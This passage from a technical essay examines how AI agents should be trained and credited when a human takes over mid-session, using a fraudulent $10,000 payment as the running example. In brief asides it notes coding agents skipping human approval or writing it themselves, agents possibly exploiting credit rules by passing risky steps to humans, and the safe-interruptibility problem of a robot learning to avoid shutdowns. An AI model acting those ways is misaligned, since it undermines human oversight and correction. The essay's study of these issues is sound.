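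The other doctrine concerns an *intervening act*, a later action that "breaks the chain of causation" and relieves the earlier party of responsibility. In English criminal law, a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult usually breaks the chain. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the first man had not caused the death, because the second had freely chosen to inject the drug.

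A later careless act, by contrast, doesn't usually relieve the earlier party of liability for negligence if that party should have foreseen it. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case relied on this rule. They argued that Tesla could escape liability only if McGee's conduct had been highly unusual or bizarre, and that it isn't unusual or bizarre for a driver to reach for his phone.

Whether the human's click breaks the chain depends on what she knew:

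- **In the lost payment, it probably doesn't.** She chose to click, but she didn't know that the details were false. Her mistake was also easy to foresee, since she misses seven false accounts in ten.
- **If the screen had warned her that the account was new**, the agent's maker would have a better argument. She would have known about the risk and accepted it. The company could reply that people often click through warnings and that the maker knew this.
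- **If she had recognised the fraud and confirmed anyway**, perhaps for a share of the money, the chain would almost certainly be broken. The agent's unchecked entry would then be little more than an opportunity that she used.

Nobody lost anything from the repaired payment, so a court would have no reason to look at the agent's mistake, even though it was identical.

If the chain holds, somebody still has to answer for the agent's part. The jury in the Tesla case assigned no percentage of the fault to Autopilot, because courts put liability on people and companies. The $7,000 that the expected-loss method assigned to the agent would therefore have to fall on someone else, such as the company that used it, the vendor that supplied it or the bank that sent the money. The company has lost the $10,000, so it has to find someone to claim it from. The vendor's terms may make users responsible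 for the agent's mistakes, as Google tells its own users they are, and the bank may decide that the human consented to the payment. In that case, the company may be left with only a claim against a fraudster it can't find.

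## Should the agent be trained on the human's steps?

The agent's developer may want to train the next model on the session, regardless of who bears the $10,000 loss. The developer can leave out the human's login and click at step 4, train the model to copy them, or give them partial weight.

### The training update

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its probabilities. Methods that learn from a reward mostly use some version of the *policy gradient*:

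change in weights ∝ Σₜ mₜ × Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Σₜ means that the software adds up the terms for every step t in the trajectory. Each term has three factors:

- **∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)** is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the situation is everything in the model's input at that point.
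- **Aₜ** is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage determines how strong the push is.
- **mₜ** is the *loss mask*, a switch that is 1 if the step counts towards the update and 0 if it doesn't.

If nobody labels step 4 as the human's, its mask is 1, like the others. With the group average of 0.3 from the first section, the update for the repaired session then includes 0.7 × ∇ log π(correct the account, then confirm), which reinforces an action the model didn't choose. The update for the lost session includes −0.3 × ∇ log π(confirm), which penalises the model for the human's click.

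This mistake can happen because software often converts a person's mouse clicks into something that looks like a model's output. *CowPilot* (2025) describes the tool that Guo and colleagues used to record their mixed sessions. To resume after a takeover, the agent needs a record of the user's actions, so a language model rewrites the user's raw clicks and keystrokes as a list in the agent's own action format. Without Guo's record of who took each step, a training pipeline would have little basis for distinguishing the user's steps from the agent's.

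### Masking the human's steps

Developers routinely mask text that the model reads but shouldn't learn to write, such as user messages and tool outputs. For example, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues mask everything the environment returns when they train coding agents (*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, 2025). If a developer masks step 4, the human's click produces no update but stays in the context, so the model can still learn the next step, filing the receipt. A takeover that reaches the model only as a screenshot is masked automatically, because the screenshot counts as tool output.

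Masking is the cautious choice when nobody knows how good the human's steps were, but it discards the good ones. Step 4, her correction, is the only step in either session that deals with the fraud, and the agent would learn nothing from it if it were masked. Masking it also leaves open whether the agent's own steps should get the reward that her correction earned.

### Copying the human's steps

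*Imitation* treats the human's step as a demonstration and makes her action more likely whatever the outcome. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that several training methods share one formula, a weight times the log-probability of an action. Imitation uses the expert's actions with a weight of 1, while the policy gradient uses the model's own actions and weights them by the advantage. If a step isn't labelled as the human's, training accidentally mixes the two methods, weighting her action by an advantage meant for the model's own actions.

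An agent trained only to copy complete human sessions has no examples of how to recover from mistakes the humans never made. If a careful clerk never enters a fraudster's account number, for example, her sessions don't show what to do after entering one. This is *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent's own actions lead to. In the worst case, the resulting errors grow with the square of the number of steps. A 2011 method called DAgger reduces this to linear growth by letting the agent act and asking the expert what she would have done in each situation it reaches.

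Asking a person about every step is slow, so robotics researchers let the person decide when to step in. In HG-DAgger (2019), a supervisor takes over when the robot is doing badly, and the robot learns from the corrections. Intervention-weighted regression (2020) gives those corrections extra weight. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius, a later system, also treats takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot, and reweights the collected data before the next update.

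More recent work sets stricter rules for what the human does during a takeover. In Hu, Wu and colleagues' *RaC* (2025), the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task, which ends the session. A flag on every step records whether a human took it, and if there was a takeover, only the human's steps go into the training data. With 5 hours of data, the robot learned to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it up with 78.3% success. Earlier work on a similar task needed about 89 hours to reach 75%.

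In the payment session, the human would similarly clear the account field and then enter the correct account. The developer would keep those steps and discard the agent's unchecked entry. But takeovers give less information than DAgger. With DAgger, an expert asked about step 2 could say "look up the account we paid last time". The takeover shows only how to fix the form at step 4, so the agent might learn to correct a wrong account without learning to check before entering one.

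### Reweighting the human's steps

The human's steps are *off-policy data*, meaning that someone other than the model now being trained produced them. A developer can still use them to estimate how the agent's own choices would turn out, by multiplying each step's term in the update by an *importance weight*:

weight = (agent's probability of the action) / (human's probability of the action)

Suppose a more careful colleague takes over at step 4. She corrects false details 80% of the time, and the agent in her place would do so 2% of the time, so each of her corrections gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025. In 100 such takeovers she makes 80 corrections, which count as 80 × 0.025 = 2, the number the agent would have made. Treating her corrections as the agent's own would count all 80, which is 40 times as many.

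That may sound harmless, since the correction is a good action. But her mistakes then count too little. If the agent would click Confirm in the other 98% of cases and she does so in 20%, each of her careless clicks should count 4.9 times. Careless confirmation is what the agent would nearly always do, so that is where it most needs to learn. With the original clerk, who catches 30%, the weights are 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.067 for a correction and 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4 for a click on Confirm. The number that multiplies the gradient at step 4 then depends heavily on the developer's choice:

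| Treatment of step 4 | Repaired session (corrects the account) | Lost session (clicks Confirm) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Masked | 0 | 0 |
| Copied | +1 | +1 |
| Reweighted | +0.047 | −0.42 |

Reweighting is correct only in the sense that the average update matches the one the agent's own attempts would give. The agent would learn the human's correction very slowly, so a developer who is confident that the human was right has good reason to train the agent to copy her instead.

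The bigger problem is that nobody knows how likely the human was to take a given step. Software can record the probability a model gave each step it took, and PPO, a common training method, relies on this. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that operates computers, gives the formula, which divides the current model's probability for a step by the probability from the earlier version that produced it. If the software divides by the earlier model's 2% for the colleague's correction, the ratio starts at 1 and the correction counts in full, which repeats the 40-fold error.

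Her probability has to come from her record. The ten sessions used earlier gave a range of 7% to 65%, so the weight for her correction could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.03. Longer takeovers make this worse because the weights multiply. Three actions in a row, each with a weight of 0.025, have a combined weight of 1 in 64,000.

Some robotics systems avoid the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate how good each action is in each situation. This network can learn from anyone's actions without knowing how likely they were, and the robot's policy then shifts towards the actions with high estimates. The system stores human corrections in two datasets and the robot's own steps in only one, and it samples equally from both, so the corrections come up more often. Its average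 success rate was 100% on tasks such as installing computer memory and assembling a shelf, compared with 49.7% for imitation with the same amount of human data. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly carrying out long rescues that succeed, because the network then overestimates the value of the situations that led to them.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, use a simpler approach. During training, they add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the robot's input, depending on how well the action worked out, and then use "positive" when the robot is deployed. This lets them train on all the data, whoever produced it. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour. They label every human correction "positive", which they say is reasonable if experts always correct well,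 but they later write that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality.

### Language-model agents trained on mixed sessions

In experiments with language-model agents, another model often stands in for the human. Lauffer and colleagues had a weaker "student" model start on a software bug and a stronger "expert" model take over at a random turn. They kept the sessions in which the final code passed its tests, masked the student's steps, and trained the student to copy the expert's. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on about 1,900 sessions, half of them with a takeover, solved 23 more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified than one trained on 2,000 sessions by the expert alone.

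Nearly all of that student's improvement depended on the mask. The student solved 31.2% of the problems before training and 40% after training on the best mixture of sessions with its own steps masked. Without the mask, it reached only 31.8%. The mask made no difference for a smaller student with 7 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues let a teacher and a student take turns at random, with the teacher acting less often as training went on. As in DAgger, the teacher also gave its preferred action at every turn, including the student's. On SWE-bench Verified, this method beat the best of the other training methods by 3.9 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Human teachers would need a lot of time to do this, because they would have to give their preferred action at every step.

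*InT* (2026) tests which parts of a corrected piece of reasoning to copy in training. Training worked best on the steps up to and including the correction, using only corrections that led to a right answer at least once in 32 attempts. In the payment session, the steps before the correction include the unchecked entry, so this method would teach the agent to make the mistake and then fix it. The method probably works better when the correction replaces the first wrong step, as a correction at step 2 would.

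Paid annotators supply training steps for *UI-TARS-2*. At each decision point, the agent proposes actions with its reasoning, and an annotator accepts one or substitutes a better action and a better reason. The results become demonstrations for the next model. This improves on recording ordinary takeovers because the annotator works in the situations the current agent gets into and gives reasons for her corrections. ByteDance doesn't report how much these sessions contributed to the agent's scores.

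Copying corrections can also have side effects. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small models that asked needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fitted the request. A fixed rule, rather than a human, supplied the right action. In three of five model families, copying these corrections worked better than a more targeted change to the model. In a fourth, the copying model in all three runs failed the test for keeping its other behaviour intact, while the targeted change passed. The fifth gave mixed results.

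Human steps can also be useful to a developer who doesn't want the agent to copy them. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask the user at that moment. Users rated these agents 36.8% more useful. A payment agent trained this way could learn that people tend to step in when bank details are new, without learning to change the details itself.

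### When the human's step is a bad example

**She may have known something the agent couldn't.** If she remembered the supplier's usual account number or had a contract on her desk, the model could not have worked out the digits she typed from its input. Training on her correction could teach it to memorise that supplier's number or, worse, to replace account numbers with ones that look plausible. If the log shows that she found the number in the payment history on the screen, the same correction teaches the agent to look there.

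Developers disagree on whether they can add the missing reasons afterwards. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on another computer-use agent, a teacher model writes the reasoning for recorded human actions from the same input the agent would have had. Automatic checks then reject explanations that depend on information the agent lacked. ByteDance tried adding reasons to recorded actions and found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking, so it asked annotators to think aloud as they worked.

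The agent doesn't necessarily need her real reason, though. "The e-mail announces new bank details, so I should check them" is a good reason to stop, even if she never thought of it, but it can't explain how she knew the right number.

Screenshots can leak information too. *UI-Mate* warns that a screenshot taken just before a click may already show the cursor over the correct button. A model trained on it can learn to click wherever the cursor is, which won't help when it has to move the cursor itself.

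**Humans mostly take over when something has gone wrong.** If a developer builds a training set with equal numbers of ordinary and corrected payments, half the forms in it will have had false details, compared with a real share of 1 in 100 in an earlier example. The agent could learn to treat every account number as suspect and start changing correct ones.

There is some evidence for this from robots. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on equal parts ordinary demonstrations and human interventions, as a comparison for their own method. On two of the three tasks, this mix did worse than ordinary demonstrations alone, which they attribute to the excess of situations that needed a human. Luo's system also draws heavily on human data and does very well, but it learns from rewards and the robot's own attempts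 too. The developer of a payment agent could keep the corrections and add enough ordinary payments to bring the share of false details back to a realistic level.

**Her approval may have been careless.** An agent that copied the clerk perfectly at step 4 would miss 70% of false details, as she does. Copying only the sessions that ended well helps less than one might expect. Suppose 10 of her 1,000 invoices have false details and she catches three. Filtering removes the seven losses and leaves 993 sessions. In 990 of them she clicked Confirm on the account as she found it, whether or not she had checked it. Nearly every example would still teach the agent to confirm whatever is on the form. Filtering also requires knowing how each session ended, and a supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment.

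Lauffer and colleagues had a similar problem with sessions whose code passed its tests. Some of these sessions contained long, pointless loops, such as reading files 20 or more times in a row. Sessions with such loops were under 4% of the total for the larger model, but it scored 36.4% when they were left in the training data and 40% when they were removed.

The model should not be trained to copy even careful approvals, because their value comes from a human having given them. If the developer trains the model on step 4 as though the click were its own, the model learns to follow a request for confirmation by confirming. It might then skip the human, or write her answer for her, as some users have seen coding agents do. Developers should therefore mask all approvals and, of the human's steps, train the model only on corrections whose basis is visible in the record.

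### Consent and privacy

ByteDance also collected training data with a tool that ran in the background on annotators' own computers during everyday use and recorded them thinking aloud. Those annotators were recruited to provide data, whereas the clerk in the payment session was only trying to pay a supplier. Her employer may have accepted terms that let the agent's maker train on its sessions, but she may not know that the training includes what she does after taking over. The supplier, whose bank details are on the form, probably hasn't agreed to anything.

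Masking step 4 stops the model from learning to produce the account number there, but the number is still in the context for later steps. If the agent copies it into the receipt's file name at step 5, which isn't masked, the model learns to write the number there. A developer who wants to keep the number out of training has to delete it or replace it with a made-up one throughout the session, including in the screenshots.

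Deleting the whole takeover would protect her better, but it would also remove the evidence that she was the one who corrected the account. The developer can instead delete what she typed and keep the label that marks step 4 as hers. The label is enough to mask the step in training, but the agent can't learn to imitate her correction without the text she typed, so anyone who wants to train on it should ask her first.

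## Which of the agent's own steps should share in the outcome after a human stepped in?

Even if a developer masks step 4, the agent's unchecked entry still shares the reward that the human's correction earned in the repaired payment.

### How a rescue rewards the mistake before it

Robotics researchers often face this problem because people routinely take over from robots during training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a rescued session into normal steps, the faulty steps that led to the takeover, and the human's recovery. If the only reward comes at the end, ordinary training passes it back through all three parts. The faulty steps are then overvalued, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat them.

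The opposite error occurs when a session fails after the human has stepped in correctly. Suppose the human corrects the account number and hands the browser back, and the agent then submits the payment twice. The session scores 0, and unless the developer has masked the human's correction, training penalises it along with the duplicate payment.

Rescues also make it harder to see how much the agent's checking matters. When the details are false, a check by the agent raises the average score from 0.3 to 1 with this clerk, from 0.9 to 1 with a reviewer who catches 90% of false details, and not at all with a perfect reviewer.

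Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. An agent that always works with a perfect reviewer doesn't need to check, except to save the reviewer's time. But developers often want a system that can work alone. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as the reward a robot earns without help, even though people help it during training. For that goal, a success that needed a human is misleading evidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, counts any session completed after an intervention as assisted, even if the robot finished it.

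Part of the problem is luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays a poor game of soccer but wins because her new teammate, Megan, is very good. Simple training would make Alice more likely to repeat everything she did. The paper's method instead includes Megan's skill in the expected result once the game has revealed it. A win with Megan was likely anyway, so Alice gets almost no credit for it.

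In the payment session, the equivalent of Megan's skill is whether the human was alert enough to catch false details. Suppose the agent checks half the time, so that the expected reward on false details is 0.65. If we don't know whether the human was alert, an unchecked entry gets 1 − 0.65 = +0.35 when she catches it and 0 − 0.65 = −0.65 when she doesn't. If we know she was alert, success was certain and the entry gets 0. If we know she wasn't, the expected reward was 0.5 and the entry gets −0.5. Both methods give the unchecked entry an average of −0.35 over many sessions, but the second never rewards the agent for failing to check.

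The information added afterwards must not depend on what the agent did. Megan's skill qualifies because Alice didn't cause it. The fact that the human corrected the account doesn't qualify, because she makes that correction only if the agent has entered false details. A developer would need to know whether she was paying attention, and can't learn that from the log.

### Four rules for the payment session

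The table compares four ways to credit the steps. Each cell gives the repaired payment first and the lost payment second. Rules that compare a session with the average use an average of 0.3, as before.

| Rule | Step 2: agent enters details unchecked | Step 3: agent asks human to take over | Step 4: human corrects, or confirms | Step 5: agent files receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | +0.7 / −0.3 | +0.7 / −0.3 | +0.7 / −0.3 | +0.7 / −0.3 |
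| Only the agent's steps after the last intervention | None | None | None | +0.7 / −0.3 |
| Penalty just before the intervention | 0 / 0 | −1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Change in expected success | −0.7 / −0.7 | 0 / 0 | +0.7 / −0.3 | 0 / 0 |

**Crediting only the steps after the last intervention** avoids rewarding the unchecked entry but also fails to penalise it. In this simple form, the method also gives the receipt step credit or blame for a payment that had already gone through.

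**The penalty before an intervention** comes from *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which gives −1 to the step just before a human intervenes and 0 to every other step, with no reward for completing the task. The reasoning is that people can often spot a mistake even if they can't fix it well. After about 20 minutes of training with this method, a robot arm could fit a peg into a tight hole on every attempt.

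The method depends on people intervening for good reasons. In a simulated robot-hand task where a very good expert scores 100, the average score was 78 when the supervisor usually intervened on bad actions and 35 when it intervened at random. In the payment session, the human takes over because the agent needs her to log in. It would need this even if it had checked the account, so the penalty falls on the request at step 3 in both versions. Training can pass a penalty back to earlier steps that made a takeover more likely, but the unchecked entry did not make this takeover more likely.

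**The change in expected success** is the only one of the four rules that penalises the unchecked entry in both sessions and distinguishes the human's good action from her bad one. It is the expected-loss method from the discussion of the $10,000, applied to rewards instead of dollars.

The −0.7 compares the agent with one that always checks. An estimate learned from the agent's own sessions would instead compare each step with how the agent usually performs. If this agent never checks, its expected reward on false details is 0.3 both before and after the unchecked entry, so the entry gets 0. If it checks half the time, the entry gets 0.3 − 0.65 = −0.35 and a check gets +0.35. The agent therefore has to check at least occasionally before this kind of training can teach it to check more often.

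Some robotics systems skip this calculation for human steps. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on a humanoid robot for shops, follows Amin and colleagues in labelling every human correction "positive", whatever its estimated advantage. If a developer counted every takeover as a correction, the careless click in the lost-payment example would get the same label as the repair.

Like the dollar version, the expected-success rule penalizes the agent less when the human is better (0.7 with the clerk and 0.1 with the better reviewer). A penalty for each *correction*, ignoring takeovers that change nothing, is larger when the human is better, averaging 0.3 with the clerk and 0.9 with the better reviewer.

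Adding the two costs gives 1 in both cases. A developer who wants the agent to work alone could therefore give an outcome reward of 1 for a successful payment and subtract 1 if a human corrected the agent. The repaired payment would then score 0, the same as the lost one, and the agent would gain nothing from having a good reviewer. It would also lose 1 whenever she "corrected" something that was already right.

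Putting interventions into the reward can also distort the value of earlier steps if the interventions are predicted or logged incorrectly. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a robot system that predicts when a human would take over. To keep prediction errors from spreading to earlier steps, the system uses the prediction only when it updates the policy, and leaves it out of the reward and the value estimates. Subtracting logged corrections from the reward avoids prediction errors, but errors in the log would still distort those values.

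### Splitting the session by who had control

Fang and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning (HABC), is a fuller version of crediting only the steps after the last intervention. Behavior cloning means imitation, and HABC gives some recorded actions more weight than others.

It first uses the log of control authority to cut each session into segments, each with a single controller. It then treats them differently:

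- **In a session without a takeover**, all the robot's steps get the outcome as their label, success or failure.
- **In a session with a takeover**, only the robot's steps after the last takeover get that label. Its earlier steps stay in the stored data without one.
- **The human's steps** never get an outcome label. The robot copies them as demonstrations.

In the session with the duplicate payment, HABC would attribute the failure to the steps the agent took after the human returned control. Her correction would remain a good example to copy.

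HABC uses the labels to train two estimates. *Viability* is the probability that the task will still succeed from the current situation, and HABC learns it from the labelled robot steps in both successful and failed sessions. *Efficiency* measures how many steps remain until success. HABC learns it from successful robot steps and successful human recoveries, because a failed session never reaches success. Viability matters most early in training, when the robot often fails. Once the robot nearly always succeeds, viability is close to 1 everywhere, and efficiency better distinguishes useful actions from wasted ones.

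If p is the viability before an action and p′ the viability after it, the action's weight is

viability gain = logit(p′) − logit(p)

efficiency gain = (steps left before) − (steps left after) − 1

weight = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) × viability gain + p × efficiency gain]

The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes small differences near 0 and 1 count for more. The efficiency gain is 0 if an action brings success exactly one step closer, and negative if it wastes time. The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0 and 2. The formula favours the viability gain when p is low and the efficiency gain when p is high.

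Suppose the human's correction raises viability from 0.3 to 0.95 and doesn't change efficiency. Its viability gain is 3.79, and its weight is 1 + tanh(0.7 × 3.79) = 1.99, almost twice that of an ordinary step. HABC applies the formula to human steps only in a later phase of training. Until then, every human step has a weight of 1.

The gate is much less sensitive to a mistake made from a safe position. If an unchecked entry lowers viability from 0.95 to 0.3, the viability gain is −3.79, but the formula multiplies it by only 0.05, so the weight is 1 + tanh(−0.19) = 0.81. If skipping the check also saves a step, the efficiency gain is 1 and the weight rises to 1.64, so the robot would copy the mistake more strongly than an ordinary step. HABC wouldn't weight this entry, because it came before a takeover, but a similar shortcut in a successful session without a takeover could get a weight that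 high.

HABC also has no negative weights. It gives steps from the robot's failed attempts a weight of 0, so the robot doesn't copy them. A weight of 0 is weaker than the −0.7 in the table, which would make the action less likely.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot with three tasks. It had to put a marker in a pencil pouch and zip it up, open a paper bag and put a bottle inside, and put three items in a snack bag and pull the drawstring. Training began with 200 demonstrations per task and continued in rounds of 100 attempts by the robot. They tested each version of the policy 50 times:

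| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, same online budget as its rivals | Best HABC version after further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

With the same amount of online training, HABC did better than the other methods on all three tasks. Adding the efficiency estimate also shortened successful attempts. The first gain on the snack bag is only 5 more successes in 50 attempts, which could easily be chance. The last column somewhat overstates performance because it reports the best version, but the total gains are too large for that to be the main explanation.

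### Does the split itself help?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the credit rule. The most similar method had no split at takeovers, but it also used a single value estimate and a strict cutoff instead of graded weights. Fang and colleagues did not report results for HABC with only the split removed. The operators also completed the task after taking over, which means that many rescued sessions may have had no final robot segment to label.

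*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) comes closer to an isolated test. It compares three versions of a sandwich-making robot trained on the same data, all with the human's steps given at least nine times the normal weight. The versions differed only in how training treated the robot's own steps in sessions where a human took over. The first version gave all of those steps the normal weight and completed 14 of 20 sandwiches. The second ignored steps that a separate model had identified as failing, and the third weighted the steps by estimated progress. Both completed 17 of 20.

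That is an increase from 70% to 85%, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 45% of the time if the versions were equally good. Sa and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also tested the versions in separate sessions, so the positions of the ingredients may have varied.

HABC assumes that the log marks every takeover correctly, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that errors would corrupt the viability estimate. If a harness failed to record the human's takeover in the repaired payment, HABC would treat the session as an unaided success and label the unchecked entry as part of that success. The method is meant to prevent this error.

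Even an accurate record of who had control doesn't show when the mistake or the recovery began. Because they found that operators react some time after the robot goes wrong, Sa and colleagues start the failure label 1.5 seconds before the takeover. *ROVE* (2026), on a humanoid robot, reports that after taking over, operators often hesitate or pull back the robot's hand before they start to fix anything. With other settings unchanged, moving a failure penalty from the end of this adjustment period to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three successes with 20 trials each.

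A delay of seconds matters less in the payment session, but the mistake still didn't come immediately before the takeover. The agent made the mistake at step 2 and asked the human to take over at step 3.

The missing labels may cause a more serious problem. Because HABC doesn't label the robot's steps before a takeover, it never penalizes the robot for getting into a situation where a human has to rescue it. This is an inference from the rule, and Fang and colleagues did not test for it. Their training data limited the effect, because operators intervened in only about half of the attempts that were going to fail. The rest failed without help, and those attempts did get labels.

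The payment agent would have no such failures to learn from, because a human takes over for the login in every payment. HABC would never label the unchecked entry, whether the human caught the false details or missed them. The gap would matter even more if a developer combined the same split with a policy gradient, which can make actions less likely. The agent would sometimes get a penalty for making a risky payment alone, but never for passing the same payment to a human. Separate tests are needed to find out whether agents learn to exploit this.

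Other methods do penalize the steps before a takeover. Luo, Wang and colleagues take up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention and train its value estimate to rank them below a reference action learned from successful human examples. Their robots reached success rates of 92% to 100% on five tasks, though the method also made other changes that may have contributed. In the payment session, a ten-step window would cover everything the agent did before the takeover, including reading the invoice, which it did without a problem.

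Liu and colleagues try to locate the faulty steps more precisely. They train a model on 20 successful demonstrations to estimate progress, and look for a point before the takeover where progress falls. They then check whether, at the moment of takeover, the value estimate is wrongly higher for the robot's proposed action than for the human's. If so, they subtract the difference from the training targets of the faulty steps, reducing the last ones most.

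On five tasks, average success rose from 58.0% with the earlier system of Luo, Xu and colleagues to 82.5%. The method also trains the policy directly to prefer the human's action, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the credit rule. The method might also miss the payment agent's mistake. A form with a false account number looks just as complete as one with the right number, so estimated progress wouldn't fall. And if the value estimate was already higher for correcting the account than for confirming it, the method would subtract nothing from the unchecked entry.

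### Judging each step of a language-model agent

*TRIAGE* (2026) describes a method that has a second language model judge each of the agent's steps. The judge sees up to five steps before and five after, but not the final score, and puts each step in one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Completes a necessary part of the task | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Finds relevant information | +0.5 |
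| No progress | Harmless but unhelpful | −0.1 |
| Regression | Does damage, or repeats something without learning anything | −0.5 |

TRIAGE multiplies this credit by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the task, and adds the result to the whole session's score from the usual group comparison. A bad step in a successful session therefore gets less credit than the good steps around it.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 79.6% to 87.5% on simulated household tasks, from 70.1% to 77.2% in a simulated online shop, and from 43.3% to 48.1% on search questions. Most of the gain on the household and shop tasks came from penalising regressions. Without that penalty, success rose only to 81.4% and 73.1%, respectively.

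The judge has to be good at finding mistakes in sessions that ended well. On hand-labelled examples, the default judge scored 86 out of 100 at this, on a measure that accounts for both missed mistakes and false alarms. It scored 29 when it answered without reasoning first. Training with this weaker version gave worse results on the household and shopping tasks than training with no judge.

TRIAGE would partly solve the problem from the first section, where the scores of ten identical payment sessions cancelled out. Its group comparison also divides by the standard deviation, so the three repaired payments get +1.53 each and the seven lost ones get −0.65. If the judge labels every unchecked entry a regression and the multiplier is 0.2, each entry loses 0.1. The ten scores then add up to −1 instead of 0 (before a final rescaling), so training discourages the mistake. But an entry in a repaired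 session would still get +1.43, a large reward for a mistake.

The result depends on the judge detecting the mistake when the human doesn't. A repaired session shows her correcting the account two steps later, but a lost session shows only a completed form, a confirmation and a receipt. If the judge labels those seven entries decisive progress, each gains 0.2, and the total for all ten becomes +1.1. Training would then encourage unchecked entries. A judge that detected the e-mail announcing new bank details might avoid this.

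TRIAGE could also classify human steps, because its judge only reads the record and doesn't have to rerun any steps, but the tests didn't include human steps. The harness would have to identify which steps were the human's so that training didn't apply those steps' scores to the agent. *TRIAGE* also cautions that its categories don't prove that a step caused the outcome. Proving that would require changing the step and seeing what happened.

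*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step was necessary by removing it from a successful session, along with any later steps that are impossible without it, and replaying the rest. It labels the step redundant if the task still succeeds and necessary if the task fails. Necessary steps get extra credit, and a session loses reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps. A small model trained on these labels searches failed sessions for the first error.

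With a model of 7 billion parameters, this method succeeded on 95.3% of the household tasks and 82.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 87.5% and 65.9% for the ordinary group comparison. The method also trains on improved versions of old sessions, for example with the redundant steps removed. Leaving out this training reduced performance more than leaving out the step credit, so step credit wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

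The replay tests only steps that change something, such as filling in a field. Wen and colleagues count steps that only gather information as necessary by default, because removing them doesn't affect a replay of the remaining steps. Looking up the supplier's usual account would therefore get extra credit even if the agent did it five times in a row. Removing steps also can't reveal a missing step, and the payment agent's mistake was partly that it didn't make a check.

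Suppose a developer removes step 2 from the repaired payment and replays the rest on a test copy of the payment site, so that no money moves. The account field is empty when the human takes over. If the log contains the full account number she typed, the payment succeeds and the unchecked entry reasonably counts as redundant. If she changed only the last four digits, the replay fails and the entry may count as necessary.

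The larger problem is that the replay repeats what she did when she saw the false number. With an empty field, she might have looked up the right account, copied the false one from the e-mail or asked the agent to fill it in. The developer can't rerun the human, but could replace her with a simulated clerk who catches 30% of false details, run the session many times with and without the agent's check, and compare the average results. The difference would show how much the check changes the expected success, but only as accurately as the company knows her catch rate.

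## How does being overridden change what an agent learns?

People who override an agent during training can also change what it learns. It may learn to avoid them or rely on them, but with some algorithms it learns as if they weren't there. Most of the theory is older than today's language-model agents and comes from small problems with simple simulated robots.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

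*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets 0. The average reward for going outside is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though nobody meant the shutdowns to discourage it from going outside.

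Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, and not as something that happens in its surroundings. When the human presses the button, a fixed interruption policy such as "stop moving" takes over:

behaviour = θ × I × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (robot's own policy)

Here *I* is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that the button works. An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during learning, the robot's own policy ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

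Whether an algorithm qualifies can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. They move each estimate towards

reward now + γ × (value of the next situation)

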